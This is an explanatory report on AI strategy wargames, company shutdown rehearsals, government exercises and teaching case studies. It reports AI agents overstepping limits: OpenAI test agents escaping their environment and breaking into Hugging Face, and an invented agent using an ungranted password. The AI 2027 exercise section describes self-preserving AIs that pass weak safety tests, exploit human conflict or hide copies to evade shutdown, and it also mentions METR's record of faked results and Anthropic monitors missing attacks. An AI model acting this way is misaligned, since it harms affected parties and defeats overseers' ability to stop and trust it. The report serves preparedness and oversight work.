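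| One | 33% | 72% | 70% |
| Two | 56% | 60% | 70% |
| Three | 70% | 52% | 70% |

If Tencent has two researchers at work, Alphabet's safest move is to deploy a system that has a 30% chance of ending in disaster. Alphabet's players could use their secret action to hack Tencent and count the researchers, but all teams commit their moves at the same time, so they would learn the number only after making their choice. A promise from Tencent to stop work helps only if Alphabet thinks the chance of Tencent deploying anyway is below about 37%, so Alphabet would still race if it thought Tencent was only 60% likely to keep to a treaty.

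The result depends heavily on the numbers. If Alphabet's system had only a 40% chance of being safe today, its players should wait unless they were more than 93% sure that Tencent was about to deploy. Game theory can therefore support restraint as easily as racing. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A designer who agreed with them would probably choose numbers that reward careful players for waiting.

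### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran all of them, sometimes in pairs. For only 17 games, they filled in a form recording what happened and how far the game featured eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had run none of the games, gave each facilitator their own old forms as a reminder. The three facilitators then listed their answers separately and met to group them.

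Much of the evidence is therefore what three people remembered, in some cases almost four years later. The same three designed the game, shared lessons between sessions and wrote the study with Saeri, all of which they disclose. They mostly describe frequency in phrases such as "quite a few games", so their results are better read as a list of things that can happen than as rates.

The players were unusual too. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of eight to twelve people. Seven of these were for university courses, seven for think tanks or other non-profit groups, six for student groups, six for training courses and four for AI companies.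 Government bodies are not listed as a category, although three games are listed as "other".

When teams published their research, the companies almost always started to race. They competed for researchers and put most of them to work on making AI more capable, while spending a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was. Near the end of the game, they rushed to fill gaps in safety, preferably with government money. In almost every game, at least one team took up the cause of AI safety, sometimes halfway through.

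No team delayed the deployment of top-level AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all the games and many players had arrived already worried about AI safety. Some teams did agree to pause earlier, before anyone had reached the top level, and those games often went better. Pausing early may have been easier because, as in the invented turn, a team risks little by pausing while its nearest rival is still several steps away.

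**Agreements.** Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and explained how hard cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one team with plenty of researchers cheated. The question may have prompted some players to consider cheating, but real governments would hardly need prompting.

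One online game run by Gruetzemacher shows how an agreement can fail among people who want it to work. The U.S. team spent six fictional years negotiating a halt to most research on more capable AI. The deal did not bind companies outside the game's four teams, and those companies, which the facilitator controlled, continued their research. China secretly built up its cyber power until it was close to winning. The U.S. players agreed to let Alphabet break the deal by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet tried to build AGI instead, China attacked its headquarters, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. One of the U.S. players later decided that letting China win would have been better than risking everyone's defeat.

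Part of that crisis came from a misunderstanding of the rules. Alphabet's player wanted to research AGI in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, so did it in public. Gruetzemacher thought the open violation was unrealistic. Anyone drawing lessons from a game needs to ask players which of their moves came from misunderstanding the rules. In this game, China eventually gained a decisive lead and then spent years checking its AI before fully deploying it. By then, no rival was close enough to make waiting dangerous.

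Stealing another team's model or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Late in a game, one bloc was often ahead in research while the other was ahead in cyber power, and a successful theft on the last turn could reverse years of work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up cyber power was sometimes more destabilising than building up military power. They suggest this may be because teams can build cyber power in private, while everyone can see an army growing.

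In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Players used nuclear weapons in a handful of games. Military conflict never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to hurry. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which set American companies back but did not stop them.

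**Companies and states.** The players for China and its technology company were introduced as two teams, but they usually sat together and planned their moves as one. American companies bargained harder, and some agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources. American companies also secretly broke commitments to their government much more often than Chinese companies did. When the U.S. government partnered with a company late in the game, the company often kept the final say over deployment.

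The findings about China need particular caution. Facilitators found Chinese teams at least as careful about safety as American ones, but most players came from Europe and the United States and were more comfortable playing Western leaders. When British students play the Chinese government, for example, their decisions are better evidence of what they think of China than of how its government would act.

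Some evidence about racing comes from outside role-play. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired anonymous participants as rival companies. Each chose safe or unsafe development in every round, and whoever had taken more steps by the end won. Falling behind drove participants towards unsafe development, which fits the behaviour of losing teams in Intelligence Rising. No facilitator told the participants a story about AI, though the experimenters still decided what winning was worth.

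Participants in the experiment also didn't know exactly when it would end, only that it would last at least five rounds and about ten on average. In Intelligence Rising, players can see the end of the session coming, and many betrayals and attacks happen in the closing minutes, when nobody will have to live with the consequences. Organisers of strategy games could choose the final turn with a hidden dice roll and see whether agreements last longer.

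### Giving the AI a player

In Intelligence Rising, teams build and own AI, whereas the AI Futures Project's exercise also has participants play the AIs. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a session that opens in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Other participants play the U.S. government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, and the press and public. Turns last about thirty minutes and cover one to three months. A facilitator known as "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

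The researcher Steven Adler played the AI in a session with about a dozen people, whose roles included a president, a chief of staff and a single representative for everyone working on AI safety. AI progress followed the fast pace of *AI 2027*, so Adler's character became more capable every round. Dice determined its values at the start. It was not evil, but it had to put its survival ahead of doing right by humanity whenever the two conflicted.

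The game sets the AI's values by dice because the project's staff believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. The dice also stop the other players from assuming that the AI is a friend or an enemy. The weakness, as Adler admits, is that a person has to play something much cleverer than any person, so Adler's plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. The facilitator can compensate by letting mediocre plans succeed, but then the facilitator is deciding how powerful superintelligence is.

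One participant played two versions of the exercise. In the first, a competent U.S. president who was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause its development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, while the other human players behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

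The participant's explanation was bargaining power. If talks failed, the United States could expect to win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that left it a share of the future. In the first game, even partners such as Brazil would not back a Chinese counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", it was China that wanted the pause, but it had less computing power and influence, and nothing to offer an American government that didn't see the danger. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to build a coalition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought a bolder China might have done better.

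The AI in the second game wanted power but kept to certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would never engage in, so it passed. It then used conflicts between humans to advance its goals.

Two sessions are too few to show that a pause works only if Washington proposes it. The players and the AI's goals could differ between sessions, as well as the governments' attitudes, and any of these might explain the result. A better test would keep the AI's goals fixed and run each version several times with new players. Even so, the comparison is useful to anyone who favours a pause because it raises the question of what the weaker side could offer.

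### The circularity objection

In a strategy game too, the results can reflect the designers' assumptions, because the designers decide how technology advances, how likely an attack is to work and what counts as safe. Critics can call this circular, since people who expect a race to end badly tend to write rules that make it end badly. In *Wargaming AGI development*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought military wargames were much better grounded because AI games are so speculative. A general can compare the tanks in a wargame with real ones, but nobody can check a game's version of superintelligence that way.

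*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, held in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and former officials. After the AI openly turned against its makers, governments all over the world unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then copies were hiding on scattered computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that the surviving AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, and so humanity had lost. The delay in shutting down the servers arose during play, but the players judged the game lost because of their opinion of superintelligence, which most of them probably already held.

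In Intelligence Rising, the published rules make it possible to separate the two to some extent.

| Pattern in the 43 games | What the designers or facilitators put in | What the players did themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Governments respond too late | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early | Some government players kept working on misinformation and data rules while companies pursued AGI |
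| China nationalises companies more easily | U.S. attempts need extra dice rolls to represent Congress or the courts | Chinese teams planned together without being told to |
| Elections disrupt U.S. policy | An election every two turns, decided partly by dice | Players portrayed new presidents in very different ways |
| Nobody delays at the end | Only one team can win by deploying first, and rivals may be close | Teams turned down an explicit offer to wait |

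The finding about nationalisation is almost useless as evidence, because the facilitators made nationalisation harder for one side. The refusal to delay is stronger evidence, but it still depends on the odds that the players faced, and facilitators differed in how they judged whether an advanced system was safe. In the invented turn above, those odds alone decided whether a cautious team should race.

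In 2019 and 2020, the designers made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. By 2024 they found, to their dismay, that the game's pace had been closer to real events than their own estimates. The game was less accurate about companies. It concentrates on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but startups did much of the most innovative work.

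The most obvious way to reduce circularity is to vary the starting conditions. The LessWrong commenter suggested running many different scenarios, and the two AI Futures games show that one change can coincide with opposite results. But designers tend to vary what they already consider uncertain. Both games assumed that superintelligence was months away. The version that humans won also resembled the project's own policy. Semafor reports that in *AI 2040: Plan A* the group advocates a temporary pause agreed by the United States and China. A sceptical sponsor should ask for at least one version built on an assumption the designers reject, such as AI progress stalling for five years.

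Contrary Research's game has five teams, no dice and an AI system as game master, but its world is based on *AI 2027*. If it produced the same ending as the AI Futures Project's exercise, that would only weakly confirm the result, because a game that copies a scenario is not an independent check.

Outside referees can help with rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run games about AI so that people can compare the results. Changing only the referee takes less work. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) did this in an exercise with seven roles to test AI judges. The players' moves followed a fixed script, so nobody could react to a ruling. In ordinary play, one different ruling changes what everybody does next, and by the fifth round nobody can tell whether the referee or the players caused a different result.

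After a game, organisers could give three experts with different views a list of the moves from the most important turn and ask each to write down the odds of every move succeeding. If one expert gives a cyberattack a 20% chance and another gives it 70%, the after-action report should not treat its success as a finding. Dice stop a facilitator from choosing an outcome, but they don't solve this problem, because the facilitator still chooses how many dice to roll and what a success means.

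Publishing a game's rules lets people who didn't play find its assumptions. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls wargames run by and for the U.S. government "expensive, opaque, and prone to hyperbole". Games about AI are often opaque too. Intelligence Rising's introductory slides are public, but they leave out how to determine whether an AI system in the game is safe. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project announced a plan for an online version of its exercise that it hoped millions would play. A would-be developer complained that the project's summary of the exercise said very little about how it worked. Organisers who worry that players will study published rules for loopholes can release them after the game.

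Even a completely circular game has some value if people treat it as an argument. It can show that a disaster follows from assumptions that sounded harmless, as in the invented turn, where everyone at Alphabet wanted safety. Players can then question the assumptions, but the disaster is not evidence that the assumptions are true.

### Short and long games

Intelligence Rising normally takes four to five hours, though there is a version that takes about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it further and that "it just doesn't work". Playing online doesn't save much time either, because players get distracted by their email. Facilitators also found it harder to follow the game across several video calls and private chats.

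A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by contrast, thought they had learned roughly as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame, a game for about 40 people, as from more than six hours of an AI Futures game. Both this player's impression and the view of designers who have spent years on the long version are weak evidence. Surveying players before and after games of different lengths would provide stronger evidence.

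To save time, The Endgame had only three rounds and no budgets or other resources, so a team could announce a new model or a cyberattack and wait for the game master to respond. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* reports that players couldn't tell what they were allowed to do. Three people playing "the public" complained for two rounds and then attempted a coup, but nobody resolved the outcome. The game had also dropped the European Union because its players had found little to do, which left the United States and China as the only states. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* objects that having just two states may presuppose a conflict between them.

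Too many rules also cause trouble. War Room (2026), a publication of the U.S. Army War College, reports that strict rules and laborious adjudication gave mixed results in the college's teaching. Running the game distracted from the subject, and a few seminars have since tried something simpler. A good compromise for a newcomer is to keep the rules that create scarcity, such as two actions a turn and a fixed number of researchers, and let the facilitator judge the rest.

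A shorter game loses different things depending on which part the organisers cut. In Intelligence Rising, the first two turns tend to be about privacy, disinformation and bias, and the attacks and broken agreements mostly come at the end. If organisers stop after two turns, players will see almost none of the race. Starting late, as the AI Futures exercise does, keeps the race. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the problem early and building trust over years, and a game that starts nine months before superintelligence leaves no time for that. Players may conclude that cooperation is hopeless when they just had too little time to try it. A group with two hours could play the final two turns, then use backcasting to work out what each team would have needed to agree four years earlier.

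## Rehearsing decisions inside companies and agencies

A procedural rehearsal is a crisis exercise in which people do their own jobs under time pressure, using the organisation's own playbook and contact list. They practise the steps needed to stop an AI model. An engineer has to notice that something is wrong, work out who is authorised to stop the model, reach that person by telephone and find the command that does it. Strategy games leave these steps out, because a team can pause its AI just by saying so.

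Smith and colleagues heard players ask for playbooks, but a playbook may list a contact who left the company months ago, and role-players won't discover this because they never dial the number. They also tend to skip the question of authority. If a deputy stands in for the chief executive, players learn what the deputy would do but not how long it takes to reach the chief executive.

Rehearsals need precautions that discussions don't. Every message should include the word "exercise", and engineers should practise the pause on a copy of the control system unless the company is ready to cut off its customers. Organisers should also decide how much warning to give. If staff know the hour, they will all be at their desks, and the response times will be the best the company could manage. Announcing the week but not the hour is a reasonable compromise.

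### From a warning sign to a public statement

OpenAI changed its response system after its AI agents escaped their controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. If responders don't identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity.

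The advantage of this rule is that the model is paused if an argument isn't resolved. If responders needed permission to pause, anyone who wanted the model to keep running could delay the pause by asking more questions. The weak point is the exception, because a tired or pressured engineer can wrongly dismiss a real alarm as false. A company with such a rule should rehearse real and false alarms in random order and count both unnecessary pauses and missed alarms.

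OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging about the monitor, but it doesn't show how the team would have responded. OpenAI could test this by sending the same alerts to staff who don't know the case and timing their responses.

A rehearsal that begins with an alert also covers only cases where the monitor works. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and Axios reports that it missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Some rehearsals should therefore start with an email from a puzzled outsider to an address that nobody in security reads.

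The steps below suit a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models.

| Step | What staff do | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | The engineer on call acknowledges the alert and looks for an innocent explanation | Minutes until someone acts, and the evidence behind any "false alarm" |
| Escalation | The engineer finds someone who may stop the model | Minutes to reach the decision-maker, wrong numbers, missing deputies |
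| Decision to pause | That person decides what to stop, and for which users | Whether authority was clear, and how long commercial staff held up the decision |
| Carrying it out | Engineers pause the model on the practice system | Minutes from order to effect, and any copies still running |
| Notice to the board | The chief executive informs the chair | Whether the board heard in time to change anything |
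| Notice to the regulator | Lawyers choose the deadline and send a practice notice | When they started counting, and who asked them to wait |
| Public statement | Press staff draft it and engineers check it | Claims that nobody had verified |

Before the exercise starts, observers can check whether authority is clear by asking each participant to write down privately who may pause the model. If eight people name three different executives, it is not clear.

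Commercial staff are harder to judge because some of what they say in a crisis is useful. A sales manager may be the only person who knows that a hospital relies on the model. The observers should note separately when commercial staff supplied a fact and when decision-makers waited for their agreement.

A company's deadline for reporting to a regulator depends on the incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several regimes. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. A company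 that misjudges an incident at first may therefore plan for the wrong deadline.

### An invented rehearsal

The company and events in this log are invented. The company has copied OpenAI's 30-minute rule for agents that it uses internally. Under its playbook, only the head of safety or the chief executive can pause the version that customers use.

| Time on Tuesday | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | An alert reports that an internal coding agent is using a password nobody gave it to reach an outside server. |
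| 09:07 | The engineer on call acknowledges the alert. |
| 09:18 | She calls the testing team to ask whether this is an approved test. The person on the contact list left in March. |
| 09:30 | She has no explanation, so she pauses the internal agents. |
| 09:41 | Customers use the same model. She calls the head of safety, who is on a flight. The playbook names no deputy. |
| 10:05 | The head of sales joins the call and asks for an hour to warn hospitals. Nobody knows whether sales can ask for that. |
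| 10:44 | A lawyer suggests telephoning the chief executive, who answers. |
| 10:50 | The chief executive orders the pause. |
| 11:20 | Engineers finish pausing the customer version on the practice system. |
| 12:10 | The chief executive tells the chair of the board. |
| 13:30 | Inject: the outside server belongs to a water company, and its pumps have stopped. |
| 14:45 | The lawyers, who had been working to a five-day deadline, send a practice notice under the 24-hour one. |
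| 15:30 | The draft public statement says that no customers were affected. An engineer points out that nobody has checked, and the press officer deletes the sentence. |

The customer version kept running for two hours and 20 minutes after the alert. The chief executive took only six minutes to decide. For 63 minutes before that, no one in the group had the authority to act. They spent 24 of those minutes looking for the head of safety and 39 discussing the request from sales.

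The delay was due more to the playbook than to the head of sales. Nobody refused the request, and the chief executive was available the whole time, but the playbook didn't list whom the engineer should call next. The company could also let her pause the customer version herself if nobody with authority answers. If she had done so at 09:41, the pause would have taken effect 69 minutes sooner.

That change would also let one engineer cut off a hospital without warning, so the company should repeat the rehearsal with an inject in which the pause itself puts patients at risk. A list of customers who need a fallback, agreed beforehand with sales, would address the reasonable part of the objection without delaying the decision.

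The afternoon delay came instead from two legal questions. The lawyers spent 75 minutes on whether stopped pumps count as "irreversible" disruption and whether the clock started with the alert or with the news about the water company. Those two starting points are four and a half hours apart, which hardly matters under a five-day deadline but is almost a fifth of a 24-hour one. Lawyers can settle both questions before an incident and write the answers into the playbook.

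### What governments have rehearsed

In June 2024, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held an early exercise in which companies and government practised together. More than 50 people took part at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, including staff from Amazon Web Services and Palantir. Axios reported at the time that CISA would not disclose the simulated incident, which is normal for such exercises.

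CISA later published *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which sets out the objectives, including examining how companies respond to a multistage AI incident. It also describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the playbook that the series was meant to produce. In September 2025 the page offered the first scenario for download but not the second. Using one exercise to gather material for the playbook and another to test the draft was sensible, since people who help write a plan are poor judges of whether strangers can follow it.

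In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the first exercise, Lucas praises how CISA ran it but finds "information sharing" too broad a problem to work on. Lucas wants to know what each party lacks and what would motivate it to take part. A company that reports a weakness risks lawsuits and bad press, while much of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. If a facilitator asks companies whether they would share information, most will probably say yes. A rehearsal could test their willingness by giving each company's lawyer a completed report and asking for a signature within the hour.

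On 18 May 2026 the cyber group of the G7, seven large advanced economies, completed a simulation of a large-scale cyberattack on all its members. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities were among the participants, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. In a July notice from the Bank of Canada (2026), Governor Tiff Macklem spoke of better resilience "both individually and collectively". Outsiders could judge that claim better if they knew, for example, how long one central bank took to reach another during the exercise.

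The G7 plans to hold its next exercises on AI, but few details are public. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced them on 16 October 2026, after a meeting in Bangkok. Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, relays a Reuters report that ministers and central bank governors had decided to test how the financial system copes with AI-driven cyberattacks. A vaguer statement from the French presidency, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, said that the ministers and governors discussed how the most advanced models affect cyber risk and ways to strengthen collective preparedness. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) adds that officials had set no date, and explains that one incident can spread to many banks because they rely on the same providers. The Treasury's list for the May simulation names only public authorities.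 If the new exercises also leave out cloud and AI companies, officials will have to guess how quickly a provider would cut off an attacker.

### The lawmakers' exercise

On 21 July 2026, the think tank CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two US House committees played officials and advisers defending the United States during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent, Red Kraken, played Beijing. In a real crisis, the members would instead question officials and vote on money and emergency powers. An exercise like this may teach them what officials face, but it does not test whether Congress could pass a law in a week.

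CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game between the Americans and an attacker, also called Red Kraken. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five were related to AI, such as logistics software. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first move, the Americans spread their defences and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. By the third move, Red Kraken was attacking undefended AI software used to schedule cargo.

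CSIS concludes that an attacker could slow an American deployment by shifting to poorly protected targets. The game's scoring helps produce that result. In an invented example, each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target. The attacker can then put five on each of four targets and win all four. Real ports may be just as hard to defend, but the game can't show that.

Some of the lessons drawn afterwards went well beyond the game. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, said it was time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race". Under the published rules, however, players defend transport networks rather than compete in a race. McCaul's suggestion that cyber weapons might become part of American military sales abroad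 is closer to the scenario, since he thought Taiwan was badly prepared. CSIS recommends that Congress fund more games with AI agents and work with think tanks like CSIS, advice in which it has an obvious interest.

CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) were public and announced that the game itself would be private. Reporters received a written outline of the scenario and then had to leave so that lawmakers could speak more candidly, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). CSIS later described each move, explaining the software's choices in more detail than the lawmakers', but did not report what individual members argued for or where they disagreed.

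### When a company rehearses a backlash

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through how the public and politicians would respond to an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

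Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, interprets the companies' planning as preparation for a revolt "against their products". Much of what Curi describes supports that reading. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. A company seems to be protecting itself if it expects its industry to cause serious harm within a year and spends its planning time on the politics.

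This work could also serve the public interest, because laws written in a panic can fail to reduce the danger. The planners expect Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly, but closing the American companies would leave open-weight models in criminals' hands. Experts doubt that a required "kill switch" could turn off all AI systems. A legislator who hears this before a disaster may write a better law, and the companies know more about the technology than most of Congress does. But the companies would also profit from many of these arguments, which makes their advice hard to weigh even when it is correct.

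Both motives are probably present, and one exercise can serve both. Judging by Curi's evidence, though, this planning is more about self-protection than harm reduction, because it has mainly led to lobbying or something close to it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is better evidence of harm reduction, since it commits staff to stopping work that the company wants done.

An outsider who could see the exercise materials could judge the exercise more fairly. The exercise can reduce harm if the scenario allows the company to be at fault and the participants include the people who would stop the model. The results matter more than either condition. Faster shutdowns and earlier warnings to affected customers help other people at some expense to the company. If the exercise produces only messages for Congress, the company has only practised defending itself.

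### Secrecy and the law

Companies have good reasons to keep some results private. An attacker could learn from the log above to strike while the head of safety is on a plane. Staff may also hide mistakes if they expect them to come up in a newspaper or in court. But secrecy also protects a company that rehearsed badly or never rehearsed the decision to pause. Once the invented company has fixed its contact list, it could safely publish that its pause took 140 minutes, along with the time from its next attempt. It could give the full log to a regulator or an outside auditor.

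Zhang and colleagues report that the European Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require written safety frameworks and prompt incident reports. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding European law. Zhang and colleagues mention no duty to hold exercises under any of the three, though they may have left one out, since they only summarize the rules and say they care more about preventing emergencies than about responding to them. They describe Chinese guidelines that go somewhat further, calling on providers of generative AI to invest in preparation before an emergency and to assess their own response afterwards.

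A company's lawyers should check whether the relevant texts require exercises, including the White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026. A company can meet a promise to maintain response procedures with a document that nobody has ever tried to use. A real duty to run exercises would specify how often the company must run them and who sees the results.

SB 53 does offer one way to create such a duty without a new law, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company wrote an annual rehearsal of its pause procedure into its framework, it would have to hold one.

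## Preparing and teaching case studies

Teachers can build case studies from the accounts that companies, victims, journalists and sometimes investigators publish after a serious incident. These accounts describe what people did and when, whereas outsiders seldom learn how a company did in a rehearsal. The people involved were risking real money and careers, and many did not yet know they were in a crisis.

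### Writing the case

1. Choose a decision that somebody had to take on a particular day. "What went wrong with AI testing?" is a topic. "Do we restart the tests tomorrow?" is a decision, and sensible people could answer it either way.
2. Gather records from parties with different interests, such as the company and the victim. A statement from the middle of a crisis is the best guide to what its author believed at the time. A report from months later is usually better on what had actually happened.
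3. Draw up a grid of people and dates, and enter in each box only what that person knew on that date. If the records don't fill a box, leave it empty.
4. Stop the story just before the outcome. Take out later facts, and also words such as "ignored" and "missed", which give the ending away.
5. Ask every learner for a written decision, the reasons for it, and the chance that it will turn out badly. Do this before any discussion, or the most confident speaker will answer for everyone.
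6. Reveal the rest in the order in which the people involved found it out.
7. Put a second case beside the first and ask what principle explains both.

A ninety-minute class could spend twenty minutes on reading and writing, thirty on discussion, fifteen on the rest of the story and twenty-five on the second case. Experiments on learning suggest that learners need the second case most, though a teacher who is running late will be tempted to drop it.

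### Hindsight and the choice of failures

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, but gave different groups different endings. Compared with people who had heard no ending, each group thought its ending had been more likely all along. This effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias, appeared even when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending.

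A learner who knows that an AI test ended in a break-in will think that the engineer who let the test continue was careless. The written estimates in step five help correct this, because the teacher can read them back after revealing the outcome. If the class put the chance of serious harm at 10%, it can hardly argue that the harm was obvious in advance.

Asking learners to make the decision in a case themselves works only if they don't already know how it ended. Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin avoided this problem in the 1980s with *Carter Racing*, a business school case about a motor-racing team whose engine gaskets sometimes fail. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which the teacher reveals only after the class has decided whether to race. A recent AI incident may need a disguise too, for instance as a bank testing its trading software.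 People who work in AI will probably recognise the incident anyway. The teacher can ask them to describe in writing how events might plausibly have ended without harm, which Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 to weaken hindsight bias.

The second problem is that disasters leave better records than near misses, so teachers pick disasters. Learners then see every warning followed by a catastrophe and can't tell which warnings deserve action. Engineers had a similar problem the night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, when they looked only at earlier flights with damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so the engineers who feared the cold could not show that temperature mattered. The presidential commission on the accident later added the flights without damage. It found that all four launches at 63°F or below had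 damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

A case study of a failure is best taught alongside a case in which similar warnings led to a different result. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Choosing a companion case at random from these incidents is better than choosing the most dramatic one, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed and wrote up.

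A company training its own staff can use its log of past alerts, including false alarms. In an invented example, staff receive 200 similar alerts a year, one of which precedes a break-in, and stopping a test delays it by half a day. Stopping for every alert would mean losing 100 days of testing to prevent one break-in. A class will learn more from arguing about whether that is worthwhile than about whether one engineer was careless.

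### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to try to pass the test, without being told to. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

The first row of the table comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The other rows follow the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

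| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did | Who could have acted differently |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees warned executives by email about security during model tests | The executives, who answered that tests had to move fast to meet release dates |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team, or anyone it told |
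| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | The on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service, and took it offline | The leaders of the response |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Whoever approved the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI staff, if anyone had been watching the tests closely |
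| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was at risk | OpenAI, by also checking its own tests |
| 19 July | A new alert arrived, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests | The responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | |

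The best place to stop the story is 6 July, the day before the planned restart. Learners play the person who has to approve the restart. They know about the outage, the damage and the repairs. Public records do not show who approved the restart or whether that person knew of the June alert, so the teacher should leave those boxes in the grid empty and tell the class why.

Learners also don't know what the internal team saw in May. The teacher keeps that on a separate sheet and gives it only to people who ask whether any other team has noticed something odd. This recreates the central gap in the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not see how significant the agents' messages to one another were, although the internal team had watched an agent exchange them weeks before.

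There was a reasonable argument for restarting. Responders had fixed the weakness they knew about and reported it to the software's maker. Suspicious activity could also be explained innocently, because a test of hacking ability is meant to produce hacking. But the agents had gone outside the test, and the repairs fixed the weakness they had used without changing their willingness to look for others. Given what responders knew by 6 July, a restart looks defensible only with someone watching closely. Students who reach the opposite view before hearing the outcome will have learned something about how the decision felt to the responders.

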